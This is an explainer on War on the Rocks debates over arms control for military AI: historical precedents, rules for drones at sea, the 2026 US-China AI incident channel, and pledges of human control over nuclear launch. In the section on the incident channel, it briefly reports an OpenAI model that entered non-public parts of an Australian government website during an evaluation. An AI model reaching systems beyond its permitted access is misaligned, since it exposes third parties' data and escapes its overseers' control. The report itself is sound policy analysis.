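# War on the Rocks on AI arms control, confidence-building measures and verification

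## What would arms control for military AI mean, and when has arms control worked?

War on the Rocks is an American online magazine of analysis and commentary on strategy, defence and foreign affairs. Ryan Evans founded it in July 2013, and a private company, Metamorphic Media, owns it. Most contributors are scholars or have served in the military or government. According to the magazine's *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*, its editors look for that kind of background and reject about 95% of submissions. The magazine publishes argument rather than reporting, and the essays give their authors' views, not the magazine's. It also helped start an academic journal, the Texas National Security Review, which Evans (2017), in *National Security, Texas-Style*, announced as the centre of a collaboration with the University of Texas. In August 2024, *Announcing Sheena Chestnut Greitens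 as the Editor-in-Chief* (2024), from the university's Asia Policy Program, still described the journal as a joint partnership with Evans as its publisher. University of Texas Press has printed and distributed the journal since January 2025, according to Klein and Maguire (2025), in *The Changing Face of War*. The journal currently lists two university centres as its overseers, without mentioning the magazine.

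Since at least 2022, War on the Rocks contributors have argued over whether rivals, chiefly the United States and China, can limit military AI by agreement. Arms control is agreed restraint between potential enemies on developing, holding or using a weapon or military capability, and it is broader than disarmament. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who counted as arms control any restraint on the level, character, deployment or use of armaments. A confidence-building measure is a more modest, voluntary and usually non-binding step, such as notification or a rule of conduct, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Each side can take such a step without giving up any weapons. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement.

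An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or its own software does. An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, carries out a task without further human input. A drone that a pilot flies by radio is uncrewed but not autonomous.

The fullest treatment of the general question appeared in the Review in May 2023. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, sort agreements by the point in a weapon's life at which they take effect. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre wrote it out of work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their four main forms all have a conceivable AI version:

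| Form of arms control | Past example | Possible AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping the spread of a technology | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Limits on who may obtain advanced AI chips |
| Banning a weapon | Bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions | No armed small drones, whoever or whatever flies them |
| Capping numbers | New START, on US and Russian nuclear forces | A ceiling on armed uncrewed warships in each fleet |
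| Restricting use | The 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities | Rules for how autonomous vessels behave near other ships |

In October 2022 the US government imposed limits similar to these, with sweeping export controls on AI chips bound for China, including chips made with American equipment in factories outside the United States. Lamberth and Scharre support the policy and want Washington to keep control of the supply chain, because chips are physical goods whose movement governments can control. But China didn't agree to the restrictions, so they are one-sided denial rather than arms control as defined above. Lamberth and Scharre see them as groundwork for later agreements, but concede that they may also push China to build its own supply chain, which would weaken US control.

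### Why AI is a hard case

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity. Private companies do most of the development, largely for civilian customers, and a total ban on military AI would be about as practical as a nineteenth-century treaty against industrialisation. Many parties would have to accept any broad rule, including some that are not states. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the companies training the most advanced models can now alter global security faster than governments can design regulations.

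Between 1868 and 1936, European powers signed agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft and submarines. These agreements regulated particular products and did not try to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. When they failed, it was seldom because the product was too hard to define. By analogy, a ban on all military AI is hopeless, but a rule about one application of it might not be.

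The other difficulty is that what needs to be limited is often only software. A munition that picks its own target can look much like one that does not. Even if inspectors examined the code, the owner could load a different version after they left, far faster than it could build a missile. Lamberth and Scharre discuss several ways around this, from continuous monitoring to limits on computing hardware. There is also little precedent. According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, treaties cover some weapons with direct physical effects, while technologies without such effects have had informal cooperation at best.

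In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that treating AI as a class of weapons is a category error. Lamberth and Scharre could accept that and look for narrower uses to limit, but Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether, mainly because of how they expect China to behave. They think China trails in large general-purpose models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down, and that it would not obey the rules at home. They cite Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as precedents. Versailles is a poor precedent because the victors imposed it and accepted no matching limits that Germany would have lost by cheating. The Soviet comparison is more serious because those agreements were negotiated,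 but it supports a demand for good verification and doesn't show that every agreement would be a mistake.

### When restraint has held

Lamberth and Scharre argue that the success of arms control depends on whether states want restraint and whether they can make it work. The first, which they call desirability, depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. Horribleness includes needless suffering and harm to civilians, but also a weapon's tendency to provoke an arms race or reward whoever strikes first.

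The second, feasibility, depends on four conditions:

- The line between allowed and forbidden is clear. "Never" has generally held up better in wartime than "only in these circumstances".
- Governments are able to comply, which includes controlling their own forces.
- Each side can verify what the others are doing.
- Few countries need to take part.

Restraint on bombing cities in the Second World War ended because the condition about compliance was not met. Germany and Britain both held back at first. Then in August 1940 German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ordered the Blitz.

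That sequence also shows the force that Lamberth and Scharre think matters most, reciprocity: states hold back because they fear retaliation in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Legal status seems to matter much less. Armies broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to limit missile exports, has had some success.

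These criteria come from a modest number of cases, and perceived horribleness is easier to score once the outcome is known. There are also so many factors that some combination will fit almost any outcome in hindsight. The criteria are probably more useful for finding a proposal's weak point than for predicting whether it will succeed.

Chemical weapons are the standard example of successful arms control, but the success came slowly. The rules in force before 1914 outlawed poison gas only when projectiles released it. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* points out that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of gas but not its possession. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if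 another country broke the protocol. In practice, then, it was closer to a promise not to use gas first, backed by stockpiles.

States gave up producing and possessing chemical weapons only with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 member countries, according to Heydenrych in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*. An inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, enforces it with about 100 international civil servants, according to a June 2026 essay from Uppsala University.

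Gas does well on most of the criteria. People find it horrifying, "no gas" is a simple rule, and inspectors can count munitions and watch them being destroyed. It does badly on the number of countries, since nearly all of them had to join, but its low military value may have made up for that. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), argues that modern armies do without gas because it does not work within their way of fighting. Lamberth and Scharre similarly observe that nobody has managed to abolish nuclear weapons, which are much more horrible than chemical ones, because they are so useful politically. If Devereaux is right, the strongest states gave up little under the chemical ban, so it is weak evidence that they would give up something they valued.

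**Blinding lasers.** A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or limits particular arms, prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban depends on the purpose of a laser's design rather than its power, so the drafters did not have to guess how the technology would develop. The early rule on gas went wrong by relying on such a guess. The injury seemed gratuitous, and armies did not yet rely on the weapon. The ban has held so far, although the protocol has no inspectorate. A ban based on intention might not survive if several armies badly wanted such lasers.

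The attempt to restrain submarine warfare failed. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine is vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, so obeying the rule meant giving up the advantage of staying submerged. The rule failed because submarines were valuable, it allowed sinkings under certain conditions rather than banning them, and compliance endangered a navy's own sailors. Verification was hardly the problem, since sinkings were difficult to hide. CNAS (2022), the longer report behind the Review article, lists submarine warfare and the bombing of cities among the cases where states achieved no lasting restraint.

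### Autonomous weapons by the same tests

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. The comparison with gas holds in a few respects. Chemistry, like AI, is a general-purpose civilian science, and states banned one product of it without closing the industry, so dual use alone does not rule out a ban. The canisters at Ypres show the risk of basing a definition on a technical detail, such as a type of sensor. The Geneva Protocol suggests that states could restrict use first and possession later, although the ban on possessing chemical weapons took another 68 years.

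The comparison with chemical weapons starts to fail on evidence. A gas attack produces casualties that doctors can recognise. A strike by a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one by a drone with a pilot, and reciprocity cannot do much if the victim is unable to tell that anyone broke the rule. Lena Trabucco, in a November 2025 essay for the Hoover Institution, makes a similar point about stockpiles, noting that inspectors could count chemical munitions but algorithms leave few traces. She adds that bans on weapons central to how militaries fight have usually collapsed.

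A clear line is also hard to draw. *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute, takes as its model an older protocol to the convention that also covers lasers. The protocol bans weapons that injure mainly through fragments X-rays cannot detect, and leaves other fragmentation weapons alone. A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise single out one unacceptable feature. But anyone with an X-ray machine can test a fragment, whereas human approval of a particular strike is a matter of how someone used the weapon. Rosert and Sauer's *How not to stop the killer robots* compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, and concludes that the newer campaign's strategies were suboptimal.

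Lamberth and Scharre suggest a way around the problem of definition. If the worry is swarms of small drones that hunt people, states could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly limited missiles, which the other side could observe, and not just the nuclear warheads on them. But a ban broad enough to check would also cover remotely piloted drones, which have become everyday weapons in Ukraine, so it would be more feasible but less desirable than a ban on autonomous drones alone.

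Autonomous weapons are a mixed case on horribleness. They cause no worse wounds than other weapons, and the moral objection is to the missing human decision, which is more abstract than choking on chlorine. Stability may be a better argument for arms control. The National Interest's *AI Weapons Are Here to Stay* describes the worry that two states in a crisis, both holding weapons capable of very rapid destruction, would each feel pressure to move first. That pressure endangers the states that own the weapons, and this kind of self-interest helped produce the nuclear treaties.

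Biological weapons may be the closer parallel to military AI. A September 2026 essay from Uppsala University notes that developers of both can work with civilian equipment, and that the major powers that blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 are now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. In *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) also takes his precedents from nuclear and biological rather than chemical arms control. One of his examples is a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents.

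### The setting in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports in its 2026 yearbook that governments agree on core principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. They have not agreed on whether new rules are needed.

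The American position has changed since 2023. That year, Lamberth and Scharre cited several US documents, including a State Department declaration on military AI and a statement on human control over nuclear weapons, as evidence that Washington was trying to shape norms. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the United States promises to dominate autonomous weapons, and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued a memo on speeding up its adoption of AI. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, treats the strategy and the memo together as a reason to expect fewer limits.

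Most of the hopeful precedents come from nuclear arms control, which has meanwhile shrunk. New START, which capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 with no successor, as the September essay from Uppsala University notes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had already collapsed. The same essay argues that verification depends on mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that those conditions have passed. This probably overstates the need for trust, since under the first strategic arms agreements of the 1970s each superpower relied on its own intelligence to check the other. But satellites can spot missile silos and not the software in a drone, so verifying limits on military AI would depend more on cooperation, which has become scarce.

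Lamberth and Scharre had modest expectations even in 2023. They count more than 15 meetings of the leading military powers on arms control between 1868 and 1938, with limited results, and advise starting with something few governments would object to. They suggest an agreement on how autonomous vessels behave at sea, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

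## Can rules for encounters and incident hotlines prevent an accidental war?

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter jet over the Black Sea dumped fuel and flew in front of a US Air Force drone, then struck it. The drone crashed into international waters. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, opens his War on the Rocks essay *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) with the collision because, he writes, the same flying would have violated the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. He calls the drone a Predator, but it was an MQ-9 Reaper, a larger successor, which he identifies correctly in his longer CNAS study, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024).

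The 1972 agreement sets rules of conduct for American and Soviet (now Russian) forces and limits no weapons. Ships must follow the international collision regulations and stay well clear of each other. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with great caution, and may not fly mock attacks or drop objects dangerously close to ships. Each government gives a few days' notice of hazardous activities on the high seas, and the two sides meet every year to review how the rules are working. The agreement defines aircraft as manned, so it did not cover the Reaper.

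According to CNAS, the agreement made collisions and near-collisions between the two navies rarer and less severe but did not end them. Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones aside in the 1980s.

The Black Sea collision is weak evidence for extending such rules to drones. The CNAS report acknowledges that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented it, because nothing stops a state that wants to break them. The case shows that the rules have a gap, but not that the gap caused the collision. The argument for closing the gap has to rest on preventing accidents that neither side wants.

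Few major wars have begun by accident, as Shugart acknowledges. His best example of inadvertent escalation, a slide towards war that neither side intended, is the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964. Bad weather and false radar returns led American forces to believe that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking, and Washington escalated, though the attack apparently never happened. He thinks the danger between the United States and China is higher than history suggests, because the two countries disagree about whose waters their forces would meet in and have made little use of military hotlines. Above all, missile warfare at sea favours whoever strikes effectively first, so a commander who believes an attack is coming has a strong reason not to wait.

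### What the current rules leave out

China never joined the 1972 agreement. Instead, it has a 2014 memorandum with the United States on encounters at sea and in the air, a 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft, and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014. All three rely on the collision regulations, which determine which of two vessels must give way.

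Shugart finds that the memorandum and the Code appear to exclude uncrewed vessels because of how they define a warship. (The usual legal definition, in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, requires a crew under military discipline.) The Code mentions uncrewed aircraft but provides no means of communicating with uncrewed craft. The 2015 supplement is ambiguous about how an uncrewed aircraft should avoid a collision, and it gives little guidance on how two uncrewed aircraft should behave toward each other.

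If a Chinese destroyer and an American uncrewed vessel are on crossing courses at night in the South China Sea, with the destroyer on the uncrewed vessel's right, the collision regulations require the uncrewed vessel to give way. They also require it to keep a constant lookout. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* gives this as an example of a precaution that a vessel with nobody aboard cannot take. Perhaps cameras and microphones should count as a lookout, but then the rules need to make that clear.

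The destroyer's officers see a vessel's lights but can't tell that it is uncrewed. They call on the usual radio channel but get no answer because the drone isn't equipped to use it. If the drone holds its course, they have to guess why. A remote operator may be testing them, the software may be about to turn the drone late but safely, or something may have broken. One of the officers suggests dazzling its cameras or jamming its control link, though jamming might prevent the drone from turning. Under the 2014 memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at the other side's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it has no guidance on blinding sensors or jamming.

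If the drone and the destroyer collide, the destroyer's crew may hoist the wreck aboard. The memorandum rules out boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent, but it is unclear whether the drone counts as one. The American commander considers this theft, while the Chinese captain believes the crew cleared a hazard from a shipping lane. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship similarly picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines and kept it for several days.

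Some of these gaps may close without a deal between the United States and China. In early 2024, the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, planned to issue voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in 2025 and binding rules in 2028. But the two governments would still need to settle how to treat military sensors and control links.

### Three ways to close the gaps

Shugart's simplest option is a unilateral declaration. Washington would announce that it will apply the two memorandums and the Code to its own uncrewed craft, alone or with partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. This needs nobody's consent, though he warns that it could make Beijing more suspicious.

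A minimal negotiated version would add a few words to the existing agreements to cover uncrewed craft explicitly. Both governments would also promise to follow current international guidance as far as practicable until the revised rules arrive.

The ambitious option is new agreements, which might set aside areas where uncrewed craft operate only unarmed. These areas would probably be announced during a period of tension, since neither side is likely to accept permanent ones. New agreements could also ban nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft and create a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue". CNAS recommends taking the three options in order, each building on the one before.

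Ships already have a signal similar to the one for a rogue craft. A ship that cannot manoeuvre because of a breakdown shows two red lights, one above the other, and other ships keep clear. A captain knows when the rudder has jammed, but faulty software may keep reporting that it is working normally, so the warning might have to come from a remote operator who has lost contact with the craft. A government could also use the signal after a deliberate provocation to claim that the craft had malfunctioned.

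Shugart wants rules that each side can check by watching the other, and the CNAS report sorts possible subjects for rules by whether that is feasible. That test sorts his proposals roughly as follows. His list doesn't include jamming or the out-of-control signal, so those entries are inferences from it.

| Proposed rule | Can the other side check it? |
| --- | --- |
| Standard lights and markings | Yes, by looking |
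| Agreed conduct in routine encounters | Yes, by watching and tracking |
| No weapons in a declared area | For some craft, by visual inspection |
| No jamming or blinding of sensors | Partly, since the operator may notice interference without being able to prove its source |
| A signal that a craft is out of control | The signal can be observed, but not whether it is true |
| No nuclear weapons aboard | Not readily |

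An outsider also cannot readily check whether a craft is running on its own software or under remote control. That is a good reason to write the rules for all uncrewed craft, as Shugart does, rather than only for autonomous ones.

In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Lauren Kahn (2023) called for a broader Autonomous Incidents Agreement, also modelled on the naval rules of the 1970s. It would cover encounters and also their aftermath, which Shugart's rules of conduct mostly leave out. When a partly or fully autonomous system causes an accident, governments would have a protocol for establishing responsibility and ways to back down. But the agreement would run into the same difficulty, because the injured party would often have to take the owner's word that software, and not an officer, had made the mistake.

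### The tabletop exercise

Shugart tried out his options in a tabletop exercise, a war game played as a structured discussion. He designed it with Jacquelyn Schneider, director of the Hoover Institution's war-gaming programme. According to Breaking Defense, they put experts into a South China Sea crisis set six years in the future. In the scenario, the United States sends a carrier strike group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions. Both sides also deploy large forces of uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and small submarines, many of them remotely controlled or run by AI.

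The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses them, or accepts them and then cheats. Shugart gave Breaking Defense several reasons. The United States would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway, so it gives up little. A public declaration frames the debate on American terms and puts some pressure on Beijing. And predictable American craft will have fewer accidents even if Chinese craft are unpredictable.

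The point about predictability is the most convincing. Right-of-way rules mainly solve a coordination problem, and a Chinese navigator who knows what an American drone will do can avoid it whether or not his government has signed anything. The claim about pressure is more speculative, and a game run by two American think tanks is weak evidence of how Beijing would react. Such a game also can't measure how many collisions a rule would prevent, because it records the judgement of its participants.

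Shugart also reports that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when an accident would be most dangerous.

### Where the proposal is weakest

Part of the reason is that drones may be useful in a crisis because they are expendable. A government that wants to show resolve can shoot one down without killing anyone, and the other side can accept the loss because it has no crew to avenge. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. The loss of the Reaper fits this idea, since it led to protests but no fighting. In 2001, by contrast, a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American spy plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and China detained the American crew, which led to a serious diplomatic crisis.

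Two incidents are weak evidence, and drones may also make an accidental war more likely. If attacking drones has few consequences, states will probably do it more often, and each attack is another chance to misjudge. Shugart accepts that this sort of contestation could increase.

His own proposal would weaken the safety valve, because extending the protection of crewed aircraft to drones makes an attack on a drone a more serious breach. His answer, in the CNAS recommendations, is to let either side exempt its uncrewed craft from any rule except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needs. That makes the rules easier to accept, but it also means they would mostly apply in ordinary times. They might still help by preventing an incident that would otherwise start a crisis.

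Agreements between India and China failed to prevent violence on their border when relations broke down, but they may have limited it. The two countries had several agreements to reduce tension there, including limits on military build-ups, yet their troops fought deadly clashes from 2020. CNAS notes that the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of firearms because the agreements restricted weapons near the border. The report adds that cooperation continued to deteriorate afterwards, and that violating one rule can weaken respect for the rest.

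China's attitude may be a bigger obstacle than the wording. American officials regard a military hotline as most useful when relations are at their worst. In Shugart's account, Chinese officials treat it as a reward for less hostile behaviour, and they try to make operating near China seem riskier to discourage US forces from doing so. If he is right, a rule that makes encounters safer removes some of the deterrence Beijing wants. But he also points out that Chinese military doctrine puts great weight on "effective control" of a crisis, which includes avoiding an accidental war.

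Verification raises a similar disagreement. China tends to believe that inspections favour the stronger party, according to CNAS, and some Chinese experts think Washington abused them to force Soviet society to open up. Beijing usually wants trust before verification, while Western governments see verification as a way to build trust. This is another argument for rules that a ship's crew can check from its own bridge, without inspectors.

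### The incident channel of September 2026

The American and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Direct engagement on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina (2026). It resumed after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to set up an official dialogue.

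Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that a first session took place that September during a round of trade negotiations. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to hold another exchange by November and to create a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

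Erica Lonergan (2026), writing for War on the Rocks in early November in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the AI arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement. She thinks both sides have an incentive to take such steps, because the two nuclear powers are competing hard over AI but both fear what it could do to decisions in a crisis. She uses the Cold War to assess the prospects, but cautions that today's geopolitics and the nature of AI bring new challenges and opportunities.

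By that standard, the lack of inspectors is a minor defect, since neither government is giving anything up, but the lack of a definition is more serious. The closest Cold War parallel is probably a 1971 US-Soviet agreement that required each side to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or of unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. Those terms were specific enough to give an officer a fair idea of what to report.

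EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody has said publicly what counts as an AI incident, who will staff the new channel or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also describes a case that would test any definition. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individuals' records. It is unclear whether Washington should have told Beijing about the incident, or would have known about it in time.

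Beijing calls its talks with Washington an AI dialogue, while the White House refers to "super intelligence". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to cover the testing of advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese commentary on what the November talks will cover, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposes a more demanding agenda of shared risk grades and agreed rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, with consequences for a government that fails to report. Such consequences would move the reporting channel some way from a voluntary measure towards a binding agreement.

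MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise against going in that direction. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and includes technical experts alongside senior officials, to avoid repeating Geneva. Their caution makes sense for the dialogue as a whole, but the incident channel needs at least an agreed list of what to report, or each side will interpret the other's silence in its own way.

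None of this would settle the encounter between the destroyer and the drone. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, and public accounts of the September summit mention no change to the 2014 and 2015 memorandums. The planned memorandum on military communications is closer to Shugart's concerns, but ABC News reported that the Chinese statement on the summit gave few details.

His point about rewards is a reason to be cautious about both channels, because Beijing agreed to them when relations were unusually warm. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November despite new friction over American limits on AI chips. The relationship can evidently absorb some strain, but a fatal collision would be a much harder test. Beijing also doesn't want the bilateral talks to become the main forum for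 governing AI. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman welcomed further exchanges but said the United Nations should have that role.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no date for it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called at the meeting for closer communication on AI's security risks, but it mentions no separate exchange. Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 24 November a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described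 the exchange as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may be counting the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

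## Does a promise of human control over nuclear weapons make them safer?

The United States and China had agreed on one limit for AI before the talks of 2026. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years earlier, *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (Kahn 2022) had proposed a broader promise in War on the Rocks. “Broken arrow” is the US military's term for an accident involving a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon listed 32 such accidents in 1981, and details of hundreds more have come out since the Cold War.

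Kahn wanted the five major nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to declare jointly that they would always keep a human in the loop in nuclear command and control. This means that a person must approve a decision before anyone acts on a machine's output. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack and order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. The five would also keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms, especially autonomous ones.

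Her argument rests on these premises:

1. Militaries will be tempted to bring AI into nuclear operations, because software processes data faster than people can and spares them tedious work.
2. Doing so too early would create new kinds of accident. Training data may be poor, operators may read their own biases into the results, and small faults may cascade through linked systems.
3. When automated systems failed in the past, a person was there to stop the error.
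4. No nuclear power wants an accidental war, so even enemies share an interest in keeping that person.
5. A treaty is out of reach for now, and rigid rules would be premature. Governments can revise a declaration as the technology changes.

She also thought the declaration would be easy to accept because no country would have to give up an existing capability. Human confirmation of a launch had been standard practice for decades, and by her account no country in 2022 used machine learning in early warning, command and control or nuclear-armed platforms.

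A promise that changes nothing today would improve safety only later, by making it harder for a government to give up human control once the technology looks good enough. Such a promise may also be getting harder to make. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said AI was "now integral" to its mission, according to Daryl Kimball's speech in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was talking about analysing large streams of data, not about launch decisions. Three months later, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon than intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although AI was entering the cybersecurity of nuclear communications.

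### Petrov and the dead hand

Kahn's main example of the third premise is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an early-warning system reported an American missile attack. He correctly reported a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) explains that he was suspicious because the system showed oddly few missiles and the early-warning radars had not picked them up.

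Petrov had a second source of evidence and some idea of what a real attack would look like. In an American false alarm in November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational warning computer, and the tape supplied the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because only someone looking beyond that data could tell that it was false. A person who saw only the AI's conclusion could not have told either. The two incidents support keeping a well-informed human in the loop, which is more than Kahn's declaration would require.

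Her other Soviet example fits the proposal less easily. Perimeter, known as the "dead hand", dates from the 1980s. Once activated, it reportedly uses sensors to look for signs of a nuclear attack. If it finds them, it waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty. Russian officials said in 2011 that it was combat-ready and in 2018 that it had been improved.

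Kahn calls Perimeter the closest thing to a system without a human in the loop, but a junior officer still decides whether to launch. A declaration that required only final human confirmation would therefore permit it. Depp and Scharre want the United States to reject dead-hand systems by name, although they think existing US policy already appears to rule them out.

Perimeter was supposed to let Soviet leaders wait before deciding, since retaliation would follow even if they died. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes a wider argument for automatic retaliation, that it deters better because an enemy can't hope that a human will hesitate. He rejects this argument because a machine that nobody can stop may respond to a false signal, and an attacker could try to disable or deceive it. He also reports a consensus among the nuclear powers that the danger of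 an accidental exchange outweighs any benefit.

### Bombs on drones

Russia, at least, would have to give up more under Kahn's promise about uncrewed platforms. Ballistic missiles also fly without a crew, but she exempts them because a human chain of command, from the national leader down to the launch officers, must authorise each launch.

Depp and Scharre distinguish more clearly between launching a nuclear missile, which is a decision to strike, and sending out a drone bomber that can return, which is not. A government might send such a bomber on patrol as a warning or to position it for a later attack, and would then depend on its radio link and software, which can fail. In 2011 American operators lost contact with an RQ-170 stealth drone over Afghanistan, and Iran obtained it. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost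 communications. Depp and Scharre therefore want the United States to renounce nuclear weapons on "two-way, recoverable" uncrewed platforms.

A promise of human control would mostly formalize what the United States already prefers. The new B-21 bomber will be able to fly some missions without a crew, but the Air Force has indicated that the plane will carry nuclear weapons only with people aboard.

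Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, reportedly for a second or third strike. If Russia launched it only after a war had begun, it would resemble a very slow missile, and a rule about recoverable craft might not cover it. If Russia sent it on patrol, it would be what Depp and Scharre fear. Testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in April still listed an autonomous, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle among Russia's novel weapons. Kahn's argument that nobody would sacrifice a capability is therefore weakest in the case of Poseidon. Outsiders would also find the promise as hard to check as Shugart's similar ban.

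### What governments have promised

Three of the five powers, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, had made part of Kahn's promise before her essay appeared. Their July 2022 paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, commits them to keeping humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention AI.

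It does show why Russia was missing. In January 2022 all five jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. By July, after the invasion of Ukraine, the three Western powers were accusing Russia of reckless nuclear behaviour and urging it to recommit to that declaration. The five can evidently agree on a joint text, but such a text may not restrain them for long.

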